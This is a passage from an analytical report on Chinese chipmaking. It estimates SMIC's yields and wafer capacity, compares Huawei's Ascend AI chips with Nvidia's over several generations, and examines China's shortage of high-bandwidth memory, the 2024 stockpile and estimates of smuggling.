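N+4 will be harder to make than N+3 was. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could shrink the cell by running fewer wires through it and moving its two types of transistor closer together. The wiring layer that connects cells would then have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, so that layer would also need quadruple patterning. They think each change is plausible by itself, but expect the combination to take longer and leave less margin for error than the move to N+3 did. A theoretical N+5, with the power wiring on the back of the chip, might reach 164 million transistors per square millimeter, but SMIC would pay much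 more than a leading foundry for the same density.

Huawei doesn't seem to expect much more from finer printing either. He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, wrote in a paper that going beyond the 7 nm node requires EUV, which Huawei can't get, so it has to find another way (quoted in 吕 2026, *绝境突围的麒麟芯片*). Huawei's alternative is to stack logic vertically, which it calls LogicFolding.

The first chip to use this stacking was the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip launched in October 2026. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports an analysis of photographs of the chip, which identifies a logic die made on N+3 and a cache memory die made on N+2. So the process has not advanced since the Kirin 9030. Huawei gives a density of 238 million transistors per square millimeter, up from 155 million for the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro. These figures are not comparable with those in the table,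 since Ahmad and Wagner put the 9030 Pro's process at 113 million.

### Why big dies suffer most

A die usually works only if no serious defect lands on it. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square millimeter, then a die of area *A* catches *D·A* of them on average. The chance that it catches none, which is the yield, is

*Y* = exp(−*D·A*)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so this estimate of its AI chip yield starts from an assumed yield for phone chips. If 70% of phone dies of 137 mm², about the size of a Kirin 9030, work, then the defect density is *D* = −ln(0.70)/137, or 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. A 400 mm² die would have 1.04 defects on average, and the share of dies with no defects would be exp(−1.04), or 35%. The table gives the same estimate for other die sizes and for factories with higher and lower defect densities.

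| Die area | Yield if phone dies reach 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C die) | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| 800 mm² (near the largest possible) | 2% | 12% | 54% |

A factory can therefore make phone chips well enough but have yields far too low for large AI chips. When the yield on phone dies falls from 90% to 50%, the output of working phone dies falls by a little less than half, but the output of working 665 mm² dies falls by about 94%.

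The formula also explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm², of which eight would work at a 12% yield. It has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which 50 would work, enough for 25 pairs. Each pair has the same 800 mm² of logic as one large die, so the smaller dies give three times as many working packages per wafer. This gain depends entirely on testing the dies before joining them, because two untested dies would both work only 12% of the time, the same as one 800 mm² die.

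The formula somewhat underestimates yield for large dies because real defects tend to cluster, leaving some dies with several defects and others with none. A common variant that allows for moderate clustering, fitted to the same phone die, gives yields of 41% at 400 mm² and 26% at 665 mm². Designers can also switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product.

Leaked yields for SMIC's AI chips are in this range. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a forecast of a 30% yield for Huawei's chips by the end of 2025. If that refers to dies of 665 mm², the formula implies a 78% yield for a phone die. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, which uses N+2.

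The figures for SMIC's "5 nm" process are close to rumor. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeats a claim that SMIC's yield was a third of TSMC's and that its wafers could cost up to 50% more. Another leak put the yield at 60 to 70%, but Wccftech reports that a second leaker said the first had made it up. None of these figures comes from SMIC, and most are given without the die size. Yields are hard to interpret without it, because the same process could yield 70% on a small phone chip and 20% on a large AI chip.

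More chips are lost in packaging. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survived it, according to industry sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. If a wafer holds 80 dies of 665 mm² and 30% of them work, it yields 24 good dies. Each 910C needs two, so the wafer produces 12 chips, of which nine survive packaging.

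### Eight months from wafer to chip

JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with around three for a chip on a similar process at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The comparison is probably a little unfair to SMIC, because TSMC's three months seem to cover only the wafer. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits the eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging. It gives 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer at TSMC, plus another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging. On these figures, SMIC takes about twice as long as TSMC to make the wafer and one to two times as long to package the chip.

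Multipatterning can't be the only reason for SMIC's long cycle. TSMC's original N7 process also relied on DUV, and 3DTested notes that its cycle was never as long. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better DUV scanners, or slower tools and less automation.

A long cycle doesn't reduce monthly output once the production line is full, because wafers leave the line as fast as they enter it, but it makes a factory slow to react. Chips finished in December began as wafers in April, so most of Huawei's output in 2026 depends on the capacity SMIC had between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A long cycle also slows learning. SMIC's engineers can run two full trials a year in sequence to see how a change affects the finished wafer, while TSMC's can run nearly four.

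### How many wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. Nikkei Asia's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 22 nm and below in 2025, so 45,000 at 7 nm and below would leave at most 5,000 for the nodes in between. Some of the difference may be between capacity and output, but the higher figures deserve some caution.

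SMIC doesn't report its advanced processes separately in its accounts. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, up 34% in a year. It ran at 97.3% of its capacity, which was equivalent to 1.117 million 200 mm wafers a month, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so this capacity equals about 496,000 of the larger wafers a month, and 60,000 advanced wafers would be 12% of the total.

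The same accounts show how ambitious the target of 100,000 is. TrendForce reports that SMIC's capacity was 1.059 million small wafers at the end of 2025, about 111,000 more than a year before, after it spent $8.1 billion on new plant and equipment. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 large wafers would require the equivalent of 180,000 more small ones. Doing this alone would take SMIC's entire expansion for more than a year and a half at the 2025 rate, leaving no new capacity for ordinary chips. In the first three quarters of 2026, SMIC added capacity for only about 58,000 small wafers.

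The government has had SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei is giving Hua Hong technical help. Huawei is also building up factories that it owns or that at least work for it, though the ownership is often unclear. One of them, PengXinWei, runs pilot lines for Huawei's chips. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was founded in late 2023 and aims for processes finer than 10 nm.

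Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that its factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but there is little evidence of this so far. In September 2025 they wrote that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips except those from TSMC, and 3DTested doubts that a Huawei factory can yet make chips fit for a datacenter. Despite export controls, Patel and colleagues say, Chinese factories, even some of SMIC's, can still buy ASML's NXT:1980 scanner, which can print 7 nm-class logic.

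### Whether logic is still the bottleneck

Patel and colleagues predicted that by the end of 2025 memory would limit Huawei's production rather than logic dies, because SMIC would have enough capacity to make the dies. One of their arguments was that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

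Many reports seem to contradict them. In November 2025 the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and steering it to Huawei, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025). Nikkei Asia calls insufficient advanced capacity "a key bottleneck". Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. His remarks are weaker evidence of a shortage of advanced capacity, because the AI-related demand he described was for power, controller and specialty memory chips, which don't need SMIC's most advanced processes.

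The yield figures allow a rough check of the claim that logic is no longer the bottleneck. Suppose that all of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 were 950s, with two 400 mm² dies each, and that a quarter failed in packaging. Huawei would then need 4 million good dies. At a 35% yield, which gives 50 good dies per wafer, this takes 80,000 wafers, or 6,700 a month. That is 15% of Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 and about a third of Nikkei Asia's lower figure. At a 13% yield, Huawei would need 17,600 wafers a month, nearly all of China's capacity by Nikkei Asia's count. The claim therefore holds if either yields are fairly good or the higher capacity estimate is right.

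The banks and research firms that follow Huawei's chip production most closely disagree mainly about how many wafers it will get. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory for them. At nine chips per wafer, this would take about 46,000 wafers a month, which they estimate is roughly SMIC's whole advanced capacity, leaving none for phones or Huawei's competitors. JPMorgan expected Chinese factories to make only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei that year, according to 3DTested, which would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month. Huawei itself planned for up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

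Most of the conflict over whether wafers or memory are the bottleneck disappears when each company is considered separately. Huawei gets SMIC's wafers first, so it can run out of memory while it still has logic dies to spare. Cambricon, Alibaba and the smaller designers get what is left, so wafers may well be the tighter limit for them.

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on Huawei's best chips, but low yields and scarce wafers probably still limit how many of the simpler ones it can make. The 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei sold for most of 2026, probably uses an ordinary kind of memory that China makes in quantity, according to Epoch AI. If only high-bandwidth memory were scarce, Huawei should have been able to meet demand for the 950PR. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei would fall short of demand with a target of 750,000, and that prices had risen by about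 20%. Packaging or the ordinary memory might be to blame, but a shortage of good N+3 dies is at least as likely.

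## Huawei's Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

At 16-bit precision, the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 547 trillion operations a second, compared with 752 trillion for the 910C, which came out two years earlier. Huawei's newest chip is therefore slower than its predecessor in a format that developers still use for much of AI training. The main reason is that many 910Cs contained Taiwanese silicon, whereas Huawei had to design the 950 around what SMIC can make.

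### The line from the 910B to the 980

The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for prefill, in which a model processes the prompt, and for recommendation systems. The 950DT is for decode, in which the model generates its answer, and for training. Huawei plans to split the 960 the same way.

The table shows peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, and its last column shows the Nvidia chip with the closest speed when each chip runs in its fastest format. The speeds of the two 950s come from *Ascend 910*, an online reference page based on Huawei's speeches and technical white paper. The plans for the 960, 970 and 980 come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 910B's speed and bandwidth are half the 910C's because a 910C is two 910Bs in one package.

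| Ascend | Date | Logic dies | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Nearest Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | by 2024 | 1 × 665 mm² | 750 | – | 64 | 1.6 | A100 (2020) |
| 910C | 2024 | 2 × 665 mm² | 1,500 | – | 128 | 3.2 | H100 (2022) |
| 950PR | March 2026 | 2 × 400 mm² | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | H100 (2022) |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 2 × 400 mm² | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4 | H100 (2022) |
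| 960DT | early 2027 | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | between H100 and B200 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | – | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 | B200 (2024) |
| 970 | 2028 | – | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 | B300 (2025) |
| 980 | 2029 | – | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 | Rubin (2026) |

Some 950s are slower than this. The two logic dies have a total of 36 cores, but the 950PR uses only 32 or 28, which lets Huawei sell dies with a few faulty cores. The 28-core version went on sale in March 2026 as a card called the Atlas 350. It performs 804 trillion operations a second at FP8, or 0.41 H100e, and draws up to 600 watts. That is almost 1,500 watts per H100e, about twice what an H100 draws.

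### The Taiwanese dies in the 910C

TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, on a version of its 7 nm process that used extreme ultraviolet light. *Ascend 910* attributes the 910C's logic dies to SMIC's N+2 process, but the teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies. Each is probably right about some of the chips, because Patel and colleagues count dies from both foundries in Huawei's output.

Epoch AI identifies Sophgo as the front company that bought the TSMC wafers for Huawei. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC this way, a stock they call the "die bank". The same die can be used in both the 910B and the 910C.

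Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large enough to supply almost all the Ascends it sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, or somewhat more if many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei used about 2.6 million. SMIC made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

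Replacing the 2.9 million dies in the die bank would have been a big job for SMIC. At a yield of 30%, or 24 good dies per wafer, it would have taken about 121,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month for two years. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei has had TSMC make its server processors and the switches that link its AI chips, again through shell companies. Making these parts at SMIC instead would leave fewer wafers for the Ascends.

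The 950 is a better guide than the 910C to what China can manufacture, because Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

### Why the 950 has smaller dies and slower memory

Huawei cut the logic in each package from about 1,330 square millimeters in the 910C to 800 in the 950, most likely because SMIC's yield falls so steeply as dies get larger. The logic area fell by 40%, but 16-bit speed fell by only 27%. The 950 is therefore about 21% faster per square millimeter, which almost exactly matches the gain in transistor density from N+2 to N+3. The match may be partly luck, because other design changes also affected the space available for arithmetic. Huawei freed space by moving the circuits for external connections onto separate dies, but it also used space for hardware that makes the chip easier to program for people used to Nvidia's.

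The 950 gains more from its new number formats. At FP4, the 950DT is about a third faster than the 910C is with 8-bit whole numbers, the 910C's fastest format. Whether Huawei's chips have improved since 2024 depends on whether a developer can use FP4.

The 950PR also has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, because Huawei gave it a slower but more plentiful kind of memory and kept the scarce fast memory for the 950DT. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the chip has to read all of them to produce each token of an answer, the 950PR's 1.6 terabytes a second limits any single user to 16 tokens a second. The limit is 32 for a 910C, 40 for a 950DT and 80 for a B300. Slow memory matters much less during prefill, when the chip works on many tokens of the prompt together and so does far more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

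The 950PR has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than Nvidia's B300. It can read about 0.9 bytes for every thousand FP4 operations, compared with 0.6 for the B300 and 2.0 for the 950DT. Epoch AI considers the 950PR closer to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which uses graphics memory and has nearly the same FP4 speed and bandwidth. The B300 is more comparable to the 950DT.

### How many years behind

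If Huawei's lag is the time it takes an Ascend chip to match a given Nvidia chip, then at 8 bits it is already more than four years. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022, and the first Ascend to match its FP8 speed will be the 960DT. Epoch AI puts the lag at four years because it compares the H100 with Huawei's 950DT, a late-2026 chip with about half the H100's FP8 speed. The table below measures the lag in three ways, using Huawei's current plans.

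| Measure | Nvidia chip | First Ascend to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | H100 (2022) | 960DT (early 2027) | just over 4 years |
| 8-bit speed | B200 (late 2024) | 980 (2029) | 4 to 5 years |
| Speed in fastest format | H100 (2022) | 950DT (late 2026) | 4 years |
| Speed in fastest format | B200 (late 2024) | 970 (2028) | 3 to 4 years |
| Speed in fastest format | B300 (2025) | 970 (2028) | about 3 years |
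| Memory bandwidth | H100 (2022) | 950DT (late 2026) | 4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | B200 (late 2024) | 960DT (early 2027) | just over 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | Rubin (late 2026) | 980 (2029) | about 3 years |

Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, which is in the middle of this range. Its main evidence was the 970, the first Ascend chip it expected to come close to Nvidia's B200. Huawei originally planned to release the 970 in late 2028, four years after the B200, with a speed of 8,000 trillion operations a second at FP4, 89% of the B200's.

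The H100 comparisons in the fastest-format rows favor Huawei because they use the 950DT's 4-bit speed but the H100's 8-bit speed. That is reasonable for running a model that works well at FP4, but not for training at 8 or 16 bits, where the longer lags in the first two rows are a better guide.

All these figures are ratings rather than measurements, and the Ascends seem to fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's chips do. *Ascend 910* cites a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found the 910C to have 60% of the H100's performance when running models, while the ratings would predict 76%. However, Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that some industry experts suspect Huawei of understating its chips' performance to stay below the thresholds in American export rules, but it gives no measurements to support this.

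### Why the gap has grown faster than the lag

In its fastest format, the 950DT is almost exactly as fast as the H100 (2,007 against 1,979 trillion operations a second). Huawei therefore trails Nvidia by about as much as Nvidia has improved since the H100. The B300 is 6.8 times as fast as the H100. Rubin, the next generation, is nearly 18 times as fast as the H100, since Epoch AI's figures imply a speed of about 35,000 trillion operations a second.

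Nvidia took about three years to increase its chips' performance by a factor of 6.8, and only about one more year to increase it by a further factor of 2.6. During that last year, Huawei's best chip stayed at the level of the H100. Huawei's lag grew by at most a year, from somewhat over three years to about four, but Nvidia's performance advantage grew from about 7 times to 17.5 times.

Much of the earlier gap came from number formats. At 16 bits, the B300 is only 4.6 times as fast as the 950DT, so a developer who can't use FP4 loses much of Nvidia's advantage.

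### What the earlier 960 changes

Huawei published its first long-range AI chip plan in September 2025. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks* (2025), Huawei planned to release the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. At the Huawei Connect conference on September 17, 2026, the company moved the training version of the 960 three quarters earlier, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR one quarter earlier, to the third quarter of 2027.

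Huawei also changed the chips themselves. According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the 960PR will be twice as fast at FP4 as planned, but its 8-bit speed has not changed. The 970's planned FP4 speed rose from 8,000 to 14,000 trillion operations a second, while its 8-bit speed fell from 4,000 to 3,600. Its memory is the same as in the original plan described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei is copying Nvidia, which put extra silicon into the smallest number format in the B300.

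Epoch AI's estimate of a 17.5-fold gap assumed the old schedule, in which the 950DT would have competed with Rubin for nearly all of 2027. With the 960DT, the gap falls to just under 9-fold early in 2027. The 960PR would cut it to 4.4-fold at FP4 in the third quarter, and the 970 to about 2.5-fold if Rubin were still Nvidia's best chip. The gap narrows less at FP8. If Rubin runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as the B200 does, the gap falls from about 17-fold to 9-fold in 2027, and to 5-fold with the 970.

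These gaps might not last. Nvidia's larger Rubin Ultra has reportedly been delayed to 2028, which helps Huawei, but Epoch AI expects that chip to be up to twice as fast as Rubin. Nvidia also plans to release a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. The gap widens each time Nvidia releases a new generation and narrows each time Huawei does, so a figure for a single date can make the trend look better or worse than it is.

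The effect on the lag is smaller. At 8 bits, Huawei would match the H100 a little over four years after it appeared, instead of five. But the 970 is still due in 2028, and unless it also comes early, Huawei will lose most of the nine months it gained. The higher FP4 speeds reduce the lag more, bringing Huawei close to the B200 in 2027, a year earlier than under the old plan, and level with the B300 in 2028.

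The new date also puts the 960DT only about a quarter after the 950DT. Epoch AI expects both chips to use SMIC's N+3 process, which makes the short interval more believable because Huawei wouldn't have to wait for a new process. The 960DT's doubled speed and memory are roughly what Huawei would get by putting the silicon of two 950DTs into one package, which wouldn't require a denser process.

Huawei has a short but fairly good record of meeting its release dates. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and began selling it on March 20. An earlier chip, the 910D, seems to have fared worse. xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* gave mid-2025 as the deadline for the first samples, but Huawei's plan that September did not include the chip.

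A launch date also doesn't show how many chips customers will get. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up with demand. Huawei also cut the number of 960s it will link into one system from a planned 15,488 to 4,096. Experts quoted in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (三立新聞網, 2026) see this as a sign of limited production capacity and scarce memory, though Huawei may also have preferred a smaller system for technical reasons. If few 960DTs ship before late 2027, the typical Chinese chip will improve on much the same schedule as before. Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT, the chip usually used to estimate the lag, makes up only about a fifth of Ascend production in 2026.

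### Memory bandwidth and price

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Rubin, at 22 terabytes a second, has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT, and the 960DT would reduce that to 2.3 times. If Huawei can obtain the memory, the 960DT would be the first Ascend with more bandwidth than any Blackwell chip, and it would arrive only a little over two years after the B200.

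The gap is even smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as many FP4 operations per dollar as the 950DT, compared with 6.75 times as many per chip. The two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar.

That tie may already be out of date. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the $20,000 was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 would offer 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. These ratios compare the two products' value for money, but most buyers in China can't choose between them because Chinese companies can't buy a B300 directly at any list price.

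### Can a better system make up for a weaker chip?

Huawei accepts that its individual chips are weaker and argues that customers should compare whole systems. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle part of the time waiting for data from each other. Faster links between chips and better software reduce the waiting, so a system can get faster even if the individual chips don't. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) describes how the company put optical links at the center of its plans for the Ascend 960 for this reason.

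Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, compared the company to Apple in a talk to new employees. He said Apple did not begin as a leader in processors but gave its users an excellent experience by redesigning its chips and software. Some outsiders broadly agree. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan wrote that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever" and that the effective gap is narrowing.

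Better links can raise a chip's output only until the chip is busy all the time. Even if Nvidia's chips sat idle 60% of the time and Huawei's never did, a B300 would do 2.7 times as much FP4 work as a 950DT, and a Rubin about seven times as much. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips are actually busier than Huawei's, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

Huawei can also use more chips. It takes almost seven 950DTs to match the FP4 speed of one B300. They contain about 5,400 square millimeters of logic, more than three times as much as the B300's two large dies, and at Epoch AI's prices they cost about $135,000 instead of $40,000. For work limited by memory bandwidth, however, two 950DTs are enough to match one B300, with about the same logic area and at the same price. Huawei's argument is therefore much stronger for generating text than for training or prefill, which depend more on arithmetic.

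Epoch AI's main reply is that Nvidia is also improving its packages and systems, and starts from better silicon. The silicon in TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028, where a reticle is the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. Nvidia can also pack transistors about twice as densely in that area as SMIC can, and its Feynman chips will reportedly stack them in layers. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is not due until 2030.

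Because N+4 is only about 20% denser than N+3, Huawei has to get most of its planned improvement from larger packages. The 970 should be 3.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 8 bits. If Huawei's designs do as much work per transistor as today, each 970 needs about 2,300 square millimeters of logic, or nearly six dies the size of the 950's. A wafer with 50 good dies of that size would be enough for 25 of the 950s, at two per chip, but fewer than nine 970s. Huawei's best chip would come much closer to Nvidia's, but SMIC would get only about a fifth more 8-bit computing power from each wafer.

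## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Each Ascend 950DT needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026. Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM.

### How a factory makes a stack

The factory starts with DRAM wafers and then goes through these steps:

1. It etches narrow holes into the dies and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias, three to five micrometers wide, carry signals up and down the finished stack.
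2. It tests the dies, grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometers, which is thinner than a sheet of paper, and cuts it up.
3. It piles eight, twelve or sixteen good dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the AI chip.
4. It bonds the dies together and fills the gaps between them.
5. It tests the whole stack.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains that companies differ most in how they bond the dies. Samsung and Micron bond them one at a time, with a film in between. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. Its method is faster and gets rid of heat better, but the thin dies warp more easily. CXMT is reportedly adopting the same method, but it can't buy the same compound because the Japanese supplier sells it only to SK Hynix. Adjusting a new compound to the factory's process may take years.

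One badly bonded layer ruins the stack. If each layer bonds correctly with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability

*Y* = *p*^*n*

If each layer is stacked successfully 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks work. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, put CXMT's yield for stacking eight layers at about 70%, or 95.6% per layer. At that rate per layer, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and each failure would waste twelve dies that had already passed their tests.

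CXMT loses even more before stacking. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of its HBM dies are good, while a mature DRAM process of this generation reaches 85 to 90%. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements. Multiplying the 35% by the 70% stacking yield gives an overall yield of about 25%.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

At FP4, each of a model's weights takes up half a byte, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. Every byte of weights therefore requires four operations per token. Huawei rates both versions of the 950 at about 2,000 trillion FP4 operations a second. At that speed, the 950DT can do about 500 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to process about 125 tokens at once to use its full computing speed. The 950PR, which has slower memory, needs about 310.

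When a model processes a prompt (prefill), all the tokens are available from the start, and a prompt of a few thousand tokens keeps either chip fully occupied. When it generates the answer (decode), each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the 950DT works on one token at a time and uses less than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

Operators can recover some of this by generating answers for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, the KV cache, and must reread it for every new token. Each user has a different record, so combining users' requests helps less as conversations get longer.

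Training by reinforcement learning can run into the same limit, because the model improves by writing large numbers of answers and getting scores for them, which is mostly decode. Patel and colleagues therefore considered the slower memory used in phones and graphics cards unsuitable for training leading language models this way or for running them on a large scale.

### The stockpile of 2024

Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls took full effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western AI chips. Press reports and officials in Washington had given the buyers months of warning.

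Most of these stacks hold 16 gigabytes and are HBM2E, the generation before the HBM3 in Nvidia's H100. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the whole stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the stacks used for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. About 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight contain 6.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of the packages failed. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

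Patel and colleagues had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Their shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 include more than twice as many 910Bs as Epoch AI's calculation does. If all of those chips used memory from the stockpile, the same calculation leaves fewer than 600,000 stacks, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. So it is quite uncertain how many 910Cs Huawei could still build in 2026, though the stockpile runs out by the end of that year in both estimates.

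Whatever remains is of no use for the 950DT, which has room for only four stacks and needs larger and faster ones.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

Nobody has a good count of smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday sent HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work. Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade in partly assembled modules, which exporters can still ship legally because they don't count as finished AI chips. Chinese companies then remove the memory and put it on their own chips. Some also get HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries.

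Epoch AI bases its estimate on the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treats any revenue above a baseline as smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each, and assigns 80% of them to Huawei. Huawei's estimated share for 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

The estimate assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, which puts the cost of the memory in those 80,000 chips at about $115 million. But HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If the real price were $45, the same revenue would pay for the memory in only 27,000 chips. Memory prices also rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, which could have increased a distributor's revenue without any smuggling. However,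 the method misses every smuggler that doesn't publish its accounts. The true figure could therefore be well above or below the estimate.

### CXMT and XMC

CXMT is a large company that makes very little HBM. It began in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, the fourth-largest share. Wang and colleagues expect its capacity to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far below Micron's 385,000. But they estimate only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect that number to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026.

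The main reason is probably profit. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. A worldwide memory shortage has also pushed up prices so far that CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT would earn much less from HBM at a yield of 25%.

CXMT began trading in Shanghai on July 27, 2026, and its shares rose 466% on the first day. That made it the most valuable company on a mainland Chinese exchange, at about 3.3 trillion yuan ($487 billion), according to Fortune (2026). It raised 57.9 billion yuan, almost twice the 29.5 billion that its prospectus had allocated to projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026), nearly 70% of the planned spending is for wafer lines and better DRAM processes, and none is specifically for HBM. CXMT may have had political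 reasons not to mention HBM, which the American controls target. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT to make more HBM anyway.

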